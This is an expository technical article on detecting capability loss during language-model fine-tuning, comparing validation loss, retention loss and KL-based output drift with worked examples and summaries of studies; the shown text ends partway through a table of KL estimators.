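# Output drift and validation loss as monitors of capability loss during fine-tuning

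## Fine-tuning, capability loss and the two monitors

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one task. It can also make the model worse at other tasks. For example, a model tuned to draft contracts may get worse at arithmetic or at answering in Thai. Developers usually monitor a run by its validation loss, the model's error on held-out examples of the new task, but this loss can keep falling while other abilities decline. A second monitor, output drift, measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the model the run started with. The hope is that large drift can warn of damage nobody has tested for yet, without much computation.

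### What a fine-tuning run changes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "The court ruled in favour of the", a model might assign 0.4 to "plaintiff", 0.3 to "defendant", and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. To produce text, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

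These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the ordinary fine-tuning procedure, in which a run starts from the existing weights and repeatedly follows the gradient that raises the log-probability of the right output tokens, given the prompt. The base model is the model before the run, and the tuned model is the model during or after it. A base model may already have been fine-tuned in an earlier run. In *CapTrack*, for instance, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models that had all been through instruction training.

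Fine-tuning doesn't have to change all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut a saved checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so the tuned model and the base model are identical at the first step. Subtracting BA later recovers the base model, which makes it convenient to compare the two. LoRA does not eliminate capability loss, though. When Thede and colleagues widened the two matrices, the models did better on legal tasks but forgot more.

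Fine-tuning methods also differ in where the training outputs come from. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) people or another model supply them in advance, and they stay fixed. In on-policy training the model generates its own: it answers a prompt, a scorer marks the answer, and the update makes that answer more or less likely. Most reinforcement learning (RL) of language models works this way. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

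$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\beta}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here π is the model in training, x a prompt from the task data D, y an answer, and π_β the outside source of answers. A is the advantage, a weight that is positive for answers that scored better than others to the same prompt and negative for worse ones. (It has nothing to do with LoRA's matrix A.)

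The common RL algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, it samples a group of answers (64 in that paper) and scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four is right and scores 1 and the others score 0, the right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

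*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the standard form of GRPO also adds a penalty to the loss for distance from a reference model. The training log of an RL run may therefore already contain a drift figure, but it is worth checking which model the drift is measured from. In the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the current model becomes the reference at the start of each new round, so the measured distance resets to zero even though the distance from the original base model does not.

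SFT seems to cause more capability loss than RL. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights with SFT and with GRPO, an RL method. They found that SFT reduced the models' other abilities much more than GRPO did for comparable gains on the target task.

### Why capability loss is expensive to test for

Capability loss is a fall in performance on tasks that the base model could do and the run did not train. The older name is catastrophic forgetting, and the literature usually traces the problem to a 1989 chapter by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen on "catastrophic interference" in neural networks. Chen and colleagues score it as an average drop in accuracy over M tasks outside the training target:

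$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\text{acc}(\text{base}, T_j) - \text{acc}(\text{tuned}, T_j)\right]$$

An average like this can miss losses in capabilities that its tasks don't test. Thede and colleagues tuned an 80-billion-weight Qwen model on legal data. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 0.4%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose by 0.7%. But its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%, which a developer who ran only those two popular benchmarks would have missed.

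(Their vocabulary needs some care. They count changes of habit, such as shorter answers, as forgetting, and they use "drift" for the harm itself. Output drift in the monitoring sense is only a distance between two models, and it can be large without any harm at all.)

Testing more abilities more often would help, but the prior tasks of a general-purpose model are, as Shenfeld and colleagues put it, "vast or even unbounded", and testing even a sample of them takes a lot of work. The CapTrack suite uses only subsets of the large benchmarks, but it still draws on 28 benchmarks and computes 52 metrics, and its designers ran it three times on every model.

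Tests that require long answers are slow. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) reports using 7,445 GPU-hours to run 20 models on four mathematics competitions of 30 questions each, with 80 attempts per question. On average, one model took between four and five GPU-hours to answer all 120 questions once, and a single pass over so few questions gives a noisy score.

Tests in which the model acts as an agent, calling tools over many steps, cost even more. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses June 2026 prices and reports that one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, cost between 715 and 935 dollars, depending on the model. A pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost up to 2,270 dollars. Testing 20 checkpoints from one run on SWE-bench Verified would therefore cost between 14,000 and 19,000 dollars. Those prices are for frontier models, and testing a small model on multiple-choice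 questions costs a tiny fraction as much. Such cheap tests are worth running, but they cover only the abilities someone thought to list, and in the legal example the lost ability was not among them.

### The two monitors

Validation loss is the average negative log-probability that the tuned model assigns to the correct outputs on held-out examples of the new task:

$$L_{\text{val}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log p_{\text{tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

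The inner sum runs over the tokens of each correct output, and N is the total number of those tokens. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11. Held-out examples are ones the run never trains on, so memorising the training set does not lower the loss. Retention loss uses the same calculation as validation loss, but on held-out text or tasks that the base model already handled.

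Output drift compares two models instead of comparing one model with an answer key. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Forward KL weights each possible output y by the base model's probabilities:

$$\text{KL}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{tuned}) = \sum_y p_{\text{base}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(y)}$$

Reverse KL swaps the roles and weights by the tuned model's probabilities:

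$$\text{KL}(\text{tuned} \,\|\, \text{base}) = \sum_y p_{\text{tuned}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

Both are zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Take a prompt with two possible answers, yes and no. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after fine-tuning the model gives yes 0.9 and no 0.1. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is

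$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

The reverse KL for the same pair is 0.37. The gap widens if the tuned model almost never gives one of the answers. When its probability of "no" is 0.001, forward KL rises to 2.76 and can grow without limit as that probability falls further, while reverse KL rises only to 0.69, its limit in this example. Forward KL is therefore more sensitive than reverse KL to the tuned model no longer giving outputs that the base model gave.

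Neither formula uses the correct answer. The forward KL is 0.51 whether the correct answer was yes, in which case the model improved, or no, in which case it got worse. This makes drift easy to monitor, because it needs only a set of prompts (the probe set) and no marking, but it is also the main reason to distrust a drift figure on its own. Learning the new task requires some drift on that task's prompts.

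Output drift and validation loss both track a distance. Output drift tracks how far the model has moved from the base model. Validation loss estimates the SFT loss on held-out examples. Chen and colleagues go through the standard identity that the SFT loss equals the KL divergence from the ideal distribution of answers for the task to the model's own distribution, plus a constant that does not depend on the model. Validation loss therefore tracks how far the model still is from the task's correct answers. During a run, one distance can shrink while the other grows.

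The identity is also easy to misread, because Chen and colleagues use "forward" and "reverse" KL for distances to the ideal task distribution. SFT minimises forward KL in that sense, but this doesn't imply that it keeps forward KL from the base model low.

Representation drift is the corresponding change in the model's internal activations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, compares each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity score called centered kernel alignment (CKA).

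### Three claims about drift

*Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization* (2026) describes drift in a model's output entropy as a "reliable predictive proxy" for forgetting, one that gives warning before the change becomes irreversible. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, so it can stay the same while the outputs drift. For example, if a model's probabilities change from 0.9 yes and 0.1 no to 0.1 yes and 0.9 no, its answer reverses and the forward KL is 1.76, but its entropy is unchanged. The paper's wording is still typical of how people describe drift monitors, and it combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

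One claim is that drift correlates with capability loss across finished runs, so that models that ended further from their base models also lost more capability. Researchers can test this by training many models to the end, measuring drift and capability loss on each, and checking how closely the two are correlated. Shenfeld and colleagues mean this kind of correlation when they write that forward KL on the new task "predicts" forgetting. They fitted curves to models that had already been trained, which involves no forecast.

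Another claim is that drift early in a run predicts damage later in it. Testing this requires pairing drift readings from early checkpoints with capability loss at the end of the run, preferably on runs that were not used to fit the relationship. Drift and damage could correlate strongly across finished runs without early drift being predictive, for instance if harmful and harmless runs drift at the same pace for the first thousand steps and diverge only afterwards. *TuneAhead* (2026) comes near to this kind of evidence. It trains for a small number of steps, measures the drop in performance on a fixed task outside the new domain, and reports that this early drop is "surprisingly predictive" of how the full run turns out, even where training loss appears to improve. However, it measures early damage rather than drift, so it leaves open whether early drift would predict the outcome as well.

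For someone running a monitor, the most important claim is that a drift alarm is reliable enough to act on. The alarm needs a threshold that is chosen in advance and still works on a run unlike those used to choose it. It also needs lead time, meaning it sounds before the capability loss is measurable, because otherwise a direct test would work as well. Finally, it needs a tolerable false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless runs on which it sounds. A correlation coefficient doesn't provide the threshold, the lead time or the false-alarm rate. Suppose 10 runs in 100 do real damage, and an alarm catches 9 of them with a false-alarm rate of 20%. It will also sound on 18 of the 90 harmless runs, so a developer who stops at every alarm will abandon two harmless runs for each damaging one.

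## What validation loss shows and what it misses

Validation loss depends only on new-task prompts, their correct answers and the tuned model. A run can therefore damage an old ability without changing validation loss, and in practice runs with nearly equal gains on the new task can do very different amounts of damage. Validation loss is still a good way to detect overfitting to the new task, and it takes little compute. For monitoring capability loss, the stronger alternative to output drift is retention loss, the same calculation on old-task material.

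### Why damage to old tasks can leave the loss unchanged

Let q(y | x) be the probability that y is the correct answer to prompt x. If there is only one correct answer, q is 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest. If several answers are acceptable, q spreads over them. Written out for one prompt, the identity from the previous section splits the expected loss into a constant, the entropy of the labels, and a KL divergence:

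$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy of the labels}} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}}_{\text{KL(labels} \,\|\, \text{tuned)}}$$

Validation loss averages this sum over new-task prompts. (The same split holds at each token of a multi-token answer.) Neither term contains the base model's probabilities or any prompt from an old task.

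Suppose two runs, A and B, start from the same base model, and every prompt has two possible answers. On a new-task prompt, both runs raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.8, so validation loss falls from 1.20 to 0.22 in both. On an old-task prompt, the base model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. This probability stays at 0.9 in run A but falls to 0.5 in run B.

| | Base model | Run A | Run B |
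|---|---|---|---|
| New-task prompt: probability of correct answer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| New-task prompt: validation loss | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| New-task prompt: forward KL from base | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Old-task prompt: probability of correct answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Old-task prompt: forward KL from base | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Old-task prompt: retention loss | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The two forward KL figures for run B come from

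$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} = 0.58 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.37$$

Drift on the new-task prompt is 0.58 in both runs, so it can't distinguish run A from run B, and neither can validation loss. Either forward KL or an ordinary loss can distinguish them when measured on the old-task prompt.

With only two possible answers, the probability of the correct one determines the whole distribution. Real models choose among thousands of tokens, so two runs can have the same validation loss but different drift on the same prompt. Suppose the base model gives three answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the first answer is correct. One run ends at 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and another at 0.8, 0.01 and 0.19. Validation loss is 0.22 in both, but forward KL is 0.61 in the first run and 2.10 in the second. New-task drift can therefore carry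 information that validation loss lacks, but whether that information helps predict performance on old tasks has to be tested.

### Similar gains, different damage

The algebra shows only that validation loss can miss damage. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that validation loss often doesn't track damage in practice either. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task with SFT, varying the learning rate and the batch size. The more aggressive of two settings scored 1.03 percentage points higher on tool use, but 9.27 points lower on a suite of older abilities. On chemistry questions, choosing the settings by new-task accuracy alone gained 2.2 points on the new task and lost 7.1 points on the older ones.

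Those comparisons use accuracy, but Joshi and colleagues also looked at loss directly. They wanted to detect forgetting without testing on old tasks, so they tracked new-task loss during training, along with several measures of how far the weights had moved. They saw no noticeable difference in these measures between the settings that caused catastrophic forgetting and those that didn't. This is evidence against using new-task loss or weight distance as a monitor, but it leaves open whether output drift would work, since they did not report testing it.

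The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) resemble runs A and B even more closely. The paper reports 1,500 fine-tuning runs on models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, using text such as emails, court opinions and maths problems. It tracks both validation loss and loss on the original pretraining data, which is a form of retention loss. In a typical run, validation loss fell and then rose again, while pretraining loss rose throughout. A developer who watched only validation loss and stopped at its lowest point would therefore have seen only improvement and missed the rise in pretraining loss.

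They then replaced 1% of the fine-tuning data with pretraining data. The model now kept almost all of its performance on the pretraining data, but the lowest validation loss barely changed, so validation loss barely distinguished this recipe from the damaging one.

### When loss and output quality part ways

Validation loss can be misleading even about the new task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models overfit on validation loss after one epoch (one pass through the training data). OpenAI trained for 16 epochs anyway because more training improved both human ratings and scores from a reward model that predicts such ratings. OpenAI chose the final SFT model by reward-model score.

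In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose during training, but so did ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers. The researchers chose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) also chose its checkpoint without relying on validation loss, selecting epoch 11 of 15 by comparing answers generated for 100 held-out prompts.

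This is probably because the loss is computed on only one reference answer per prompt. Suppose the probability of that answer falls from 0.1 to 0.01 because the model now gives more probability to another good wording. The loss on the example rises by 2.3, though a reader might like the new answer just as well. An alarm triggered by rising validation loss would have been false here, at least for answer quality.

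Validation loss can also mislead in the opposite direction, staying fairly steady while the outputs deteriorate badly. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech-recognition models (Qwen3-ASR, MiMo-Audio and FireRed-LLM) on 250,000 recordings in five Chinese dialects. They trained each model for 391 steps at learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. They tracked both loss and the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript. The old task was transcribing Mandarin, which the models could already do.

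At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, error rates on both the dialects and Mandarin rose sharply within the first few steps. Across all nine runs, the worst early checkpoint came between steps 3 and 8, in the first 2% of training. At step 3, Qwen3-ASR transcribed dialect speech as strings of "today" and "only". Three sample transcripts had error rates of 178% to 200%; rates can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors. Loss only weakly reflected how bad the collapse was or when it happened. A developer who validated every 50 steps would have missed it.

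At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM soon recovered and ended up transcribing the dialects about as well as after training at 10⁻⁵, but their Mandarin transcription stayed worse than in the runs with lower learning rates. MiMo-Audio did not recover at 10⁻⁴, and none of the three recovered at 10⁻³. Validation loss did reflect the failures at 10⁻³, where it ended at more than twice its value in the successful runs.

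The early collapse probably did not show up in validation loss because the model receives the correct transcript up to each token when the loss is computed. In use, the model has to continue from its own output, so one mistake can disrupt everything after it. The lasting loss of Mandarin probably did not show up because the validation set contained no Mandarin.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the early collapse caused the lasting damage and found that it did not. They held a second copy of the model at its original weights for ten steps, then gave it scaled-down updates from the ordinary run and gradually returned it to normal training by step 70. In the runs at 10⁻⁴, this copy avoided the sharp collapse, but its Mandarin still declined towards the same level.

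### What validation loss does well

Held-out loss has predicted performance better in more recent work. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested ways to predict which SFT models would perform best after further RL. They varied the number of SFT examples and epochs, trained the resulting models with GRPO, and averaged accuracy over seven maths benchmarks. They then compared the models' predicted and actual rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical order. Accuracy after SFT gave a correlation of 0.75 for Llama3-8B and 0.78 for Mistral-NeMo-12B, while held-out loss gave 0.94 and 0.90.

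In these experiments, repeating the same data for more epochs kept improving accuracy after SFT, even as held-out loss rose. The overtrained models then gained less from RL. InstructGPT's developers and Zhou and colleagues had disregarded a similar rise in loss, but it may have reflected harm that shows up only in later training.

The correlations exclude the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy after RL depended little on the SFT stage. Held-out loss also worked only for comparing runs on the same SFT dataset. Each dataset has its own label entropy, so a loss of 0.69 is the best possible when two answers are equally common but mediocre when only one is right. Kang and colleagues tested only maths, so the study doesn't show that held-out loss detects damage to unrelated abilities.

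This finding is easy to confuse with another one about perplexity. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* and found that fine-tuning usually helped more when the training data had low perplexity under the base model. That perplexity is measured before the run starts, so it may help a developer choose data but can't monitor the run. In the example above, it corresponds to the starting loss of 1.20, which is the same for runs A and B.

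Validation loss is useful for monitoring the new task because it catches overfitting, which training loss can't do. In the runs by Bethune and colleagues, training loss kept falling towards zero as the models memorised their data, while validation loss began to rise. Measuring validation loss also takes little compute, because the model only has to read each held-out example once, and nobody has to mark the answers. By contrast, the other good predictor that Kang and colleagues found, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, requires generating at least 64 solutions per problem.

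Loss is usually less noisy than accuracy. On a test of 120 right-or-wrong questions, if a model gets half of them right, its accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, enough to hide a small decline. Loss also reflects changes in probability that are too small to change the model's answer. If the probability of the correct one of two answers rises from 0.3 to 0.45, the wrong answer is still more likely, but the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.80.

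### Retention loss as the baseline for drift

Retention loss keeps the low cost and low noise of validation loss, and it looks at old abilities. In the example it stays at 0.11 in run A and rises to 0.69 in run B. Forward KL on the same old-task prompt also separates the runs, and the two quantities are close relatives:

$$\text{rise in retention loss} = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}$$

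$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_y p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}$$

The rise in retention loss and the forward KL average the same log-ratio, but the first weights it by the correct answers and the second by the base model's own answers. If the base model's probabilities match the labels exactly, the two are equal. Störk (2026) states this result in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* for an old task on which training has converged. On the old-task prompt in run B, retention loss rises by 0.59 if the favoured answer is always correct. If it is correct only 90% of the time, as the base model's probability implies, the expected rise is 0.37, the same as the forward KL.

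The difference matters most where the base model was wrong. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct answer to an old-task question from 0.3 to 0.8. Retention loss falls by 0.98, correctly showing an improvement, while forward KL rises by 0.58 and could set off an alarm. Retention loss therefore measures damage more directly when correct answers exist.

Drift has the advantage when reference answers are unavailable, but in ordinary text the next word serves as the label. Anyone who claims that drift detects capability loss should therefore show that it beats retention loss on comparable material, or that it works where no suitable labels exist.

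Several studies already use retention loss as their measure of forgetting. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) tracks perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, after fine-tuning small models on tasks such as question answering and code. It prefers perplexity to accuracy because perplexity is smoother and less noisy. Bethune and colleagues went further and fitted a formula for retention loss at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss:

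$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D_{\text{ft}}^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here L⁰ is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of weights in the model, and p is the share of pretraining data in the mix. The other constants depend on the domain. Forgetting grows with the amount of fine-tuning data and shrinks with model size. Setting p to 1% cuts the middle term to about a quarter of its size with the constants for scientific papers, and to less than a twentieth with those for maths problems. The formula typically predicted the loss to within 1%. A developer who has fitted it on earlier runs in a domain can use it to forecast retention loss before a new run starts, and a drift monitor would have to improve on that forecast.

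Retention loss depends heavily on the text it is measured on. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences from which some of those expansions had been deleted, for example three out of six. Validation loss, measured on held-out sequences that used only the remaining expansions, fell smoothly. Loss on sequences built entirely from the deleted expansions rose early, as the models stopped producing them. But when the deleted expansions appeared only in the context, and the models had to predict a continuation that used the remaining ones, loss stayed near its optimum until training had run orders of magnitude longer.

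It is as if a model tuned on American spelling soon stopped writing "colour" but could still read it easily long afterwards. A retention set that tests whether the model writes "colour" would detect the change almost at once, though the developer may have wanted it, while a set that tests only reading would detect nothing until the underlying knowledge began to decay. The learning rate also affects the two kinds of forgetting differently. According to Luo and colleagues, halving it roughly doubles the time until the models stop producing the deleted forms, but quadruples the time until they lose the ability to interpret them.

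Like validation loss, retention loss is computed on supplied text, so it doesn't measure how the model continues from its own mistakes. This could matter a good deal for detecting capability loss, because Joshi and colleagues found that most of the damage in their runs appeared on tests where the model had to write something, such as code, worked mathematics or a response to a harmful request. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense held up comparatively well.

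A small set of direct tests can cover part of that gap. Joshi and colleagues scored nine older abilities and found that most of them rose and fell together across runs. Using the chemistry runs, they picked tests of general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts to stand in for all nine. On two other new tasks, tool use and bar-exam questions, selecting settings with these three tests led to the same choices as using the full suite. The developer still has to run the full suite on one task to find three suitable tests, and those three can miss an ability that declines on its own.

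## Measuring output drift: which distance, on which prompts

The same pair of models can have a drift of 0.08 or 16, depending on whether the developer averages the drift over tokens or sums it. The choice of distance, estimator and prompts matters just as much. For detecting capability loss, forward KL on prompts from old tasks has the strongest justification. On those prompts, it equals the rise in loss if the base model's predictions were right, and it limits how far a test score can move. Several studies instead measure drift on the new task's prompts, where neither result holds.

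### Seven measures of change

Write *b*(*y*) for the probability that the base model gives answer *y*, and *t*(*y*) for the tuned model's probability.

| Measure | Formula | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $\sum_y b(y)\ln\frac{b(y)}{t(y)}$ | answers the tuned model has almost stopped giving |
| Reverse KL | $\sum_y t(y)\ln\frac{t(y)}{b(y)}$ | answers the base model almost never gave |
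| Total variation | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \lvert t(y)-b(y)\rvert$ | the total probability that has moved |
| Cross-entropy to the base model's predictions | $-\sum_y b(y)\ln t(y)$ | the same changes as forward KL |
| Top-answer agreement | share of prompts on which *b* and *t* have the same most likely answer | changes of first choice |
| Entropy change | $H(t)-H(b)$, where $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$ | probabilities becoming more or less even |
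| Margin change | $m(t)-m(b)$, where *m* is the log-probability of the top answer minus that of the runner-up | the gap between the two leading answers |

Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to answers A, B and C. Fine-tuning might sharpen this distribution to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. It might swap the probabilities of A and B, giving 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Or it might reduce the probability of C almost to zero, giving 0.65, 0.3499 and 0.0001.

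| | No change | Sharpened | Top two swapped | C eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy to base predictions | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.49 |
| Same top answer? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Entropy change | 0 | −0.52 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Margin change | 0 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.07 |

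Eliminating C produces the largest forward KL and the smallest total variation. Every further tenfold fall in C's probability would add 0.23 to the forward KL. This sensitivity is useful if C was a rare but correct answer, and a nuisance if C was a mistake the training was meant to remove.

Reverse KL can also become very large, but for the opposite reason. If the tuned model gives a probability of 0.9 to an answer that had a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, that answer alone adds 12.3 to the reverse KL. Fine-tuning on a new answer format can easily cause this. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three models of about a billion weights on three tasks in turn: classifying central-bank statements, answering science questions and doing arithmetic. The training answers were bare option letters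 or numbers. After each task, they measured reverse KL on the next token after each prompt in a fixed reference set. After the last task, it was 8.0 for Gemma, so the tokens the tuned model favoured were typically about 3,000 times likelier than under the base model. Some of that drift may come from the model learning to answer without an introductory sentence.

The same experiment shows why entropy and margin are poor substitutes for a distance. When Llama went from the science questions to the arithmetic, its reverse KL rose from 0.66 to 3.80. Yet its entropy went from 0.91 below the base model's to only 0.43 below, and its margin was within 0.15 of the base value. Someone watching only entropy and margin would have concluded that the model was returning to its starting point. These two measures can still help interpret a large KL. Gemma's entropy rose by 1.54 and its margin fell by 7.8,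 so its predictions had become much less decisive as well as different.

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and is the easiest distance to interpret. A value of 0.30 means that no set of answers has gained or lost more than 30 percentage points of probability. But total variation barely changes when a model stops giving rare answers.

### Changed answers behind a stable score

Cross-entropy to the base model's predictions comes from *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024). It is the ordinary language-modelling loss, except that the target for each token is the base model's prediction instead of the word in the text. If the target is the base model's full distribution, the cross-entropy equals forward KL plus the base model's entropy. That entropy doesn't change during the run, so cross-entropy and forward KL rise and fall together. But cross-entropy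 starts above zero (at 0.90 in the example), and the starting value depends on the base model and the prompt set. Subtracting the value at step zero removes this offset.

Accuracy can fall only slightly while many of a model's answers change. In an example from Kalajdzievski, Llama 2 7B chat's accuracy on the harder questions of ARC, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 54.1% to 52.0% after 200 updates on OpenOrca, an instruction dataset. But the tuned model gave the same answer as the original model on only 67.2% of the questions.

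The paper slightly overstates the change by treating that third as questions on which the model now succeeds or fails differently, because some answers may have changed from one wrong option to another. The three percentages are compatible with anything from 2.1% to about 17% of the questions going from right to wrong, with gains on other questions making up the difference. Some of the changes were probably guesses that came out differently, since Llama 2 gets barely half the questions right and must often give similar probabilities to more than one option. Low agreement doesn't show whether the model lost an ability or only guessed differently, but it is a reason to investigate.

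Kalajdzievski also argues more generally against measuring forgetting by scoring models against the correct answers. If the base model was poor at a task, the fine-tuned model will score badly too, and the comparison will show little. If one part of a test improves while another declines, the average can hide both changes. And the base model's preferred next word may differ from the one in the text, so the preferred word's probability can fall without much effect on the loss. These are good reasons to measure drift in addition to retention loss, but not to replace it.

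### From one token to a whole response

For a single next token, software can compute KL exactly by summing over the vocabulary, which in current models has between 130,000 and 260,000 entries. For whole responses this is impossible. With a vocabulary of 150,000 there are already 22.5 billion possible responses of two tokens. Fortunately, the KL of a whole response splits into a sum over positions:

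$$\text{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{tuned}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{base}}\left[\sum_{i}\text{KL}\big(\text{base}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\big\|\,\text{tuned}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

The expectation is over responses from the model named first. To estimate forward KL, a developer therefore generates responses once with the base model and scores them at every checkpoint. Reverse KL requires new responses from the tuned model at every checkpoint. An RL run produces these anyway, which is probably why training logs usually contain reverse KL. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners watch reverse KL during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

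The average per-token KL on human-written text, such as encyclopedia articles, is still a valid measure of drift because it shows how differently the two models predict that text. But it doesn't estimate the KL between their responses in either direction, because neither model generated the contexts.

If the software records only the log-probability of each actual token, the average of ln *b* − ln *t* over human-written text is exactly the rise in retention loss. This is a good monitor, but it is not a KL estimate, although it looks like one, and it is negative if the tuned model predicts the text better.

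Adding up the KL at every token position gives the drift of the whole response, and dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean drift per token. The sum rises when responses get longer, even if each token has drifted no further. The mean can hide a large change at a single token. A 200-token response with a KL of 0.08 at every token has the same mean as one with a KL of 16 at one token and zero at the other 199. That token might be where the model now refuses instead of answering, so the largest per-token value is worth keeping as well as the mean.

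### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

Software often records only the probability of the token that the model actually produced, since storing a full distribution for every position takes a lot of memory. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators that work from this single probability, and they have become standard in RL software. To estimate reverse KL, draw *y* from the tuned model, let *r* = *b*(*y*)/*t*(*y*), and average one of these over many draws:

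$$k_1=-\ln r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2,\qquad k_3=(r-1)-\ln r$$

k1 follows directly from the definition of KL. It is right on average, but individual values are often negative and they vary a lot. k2 is never negative and varies less, but it is biased. k3 adds *r* − 1 to k1. This term averages zero and tends to move in the opposite direction from k1, so it can cancel some of the noise without adding bias. For forward KL, the developer draws from the base model instead and turns the ratio upside down.

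Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives bias and standard deviation for a single draw, as multiples of the true KL.

| | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
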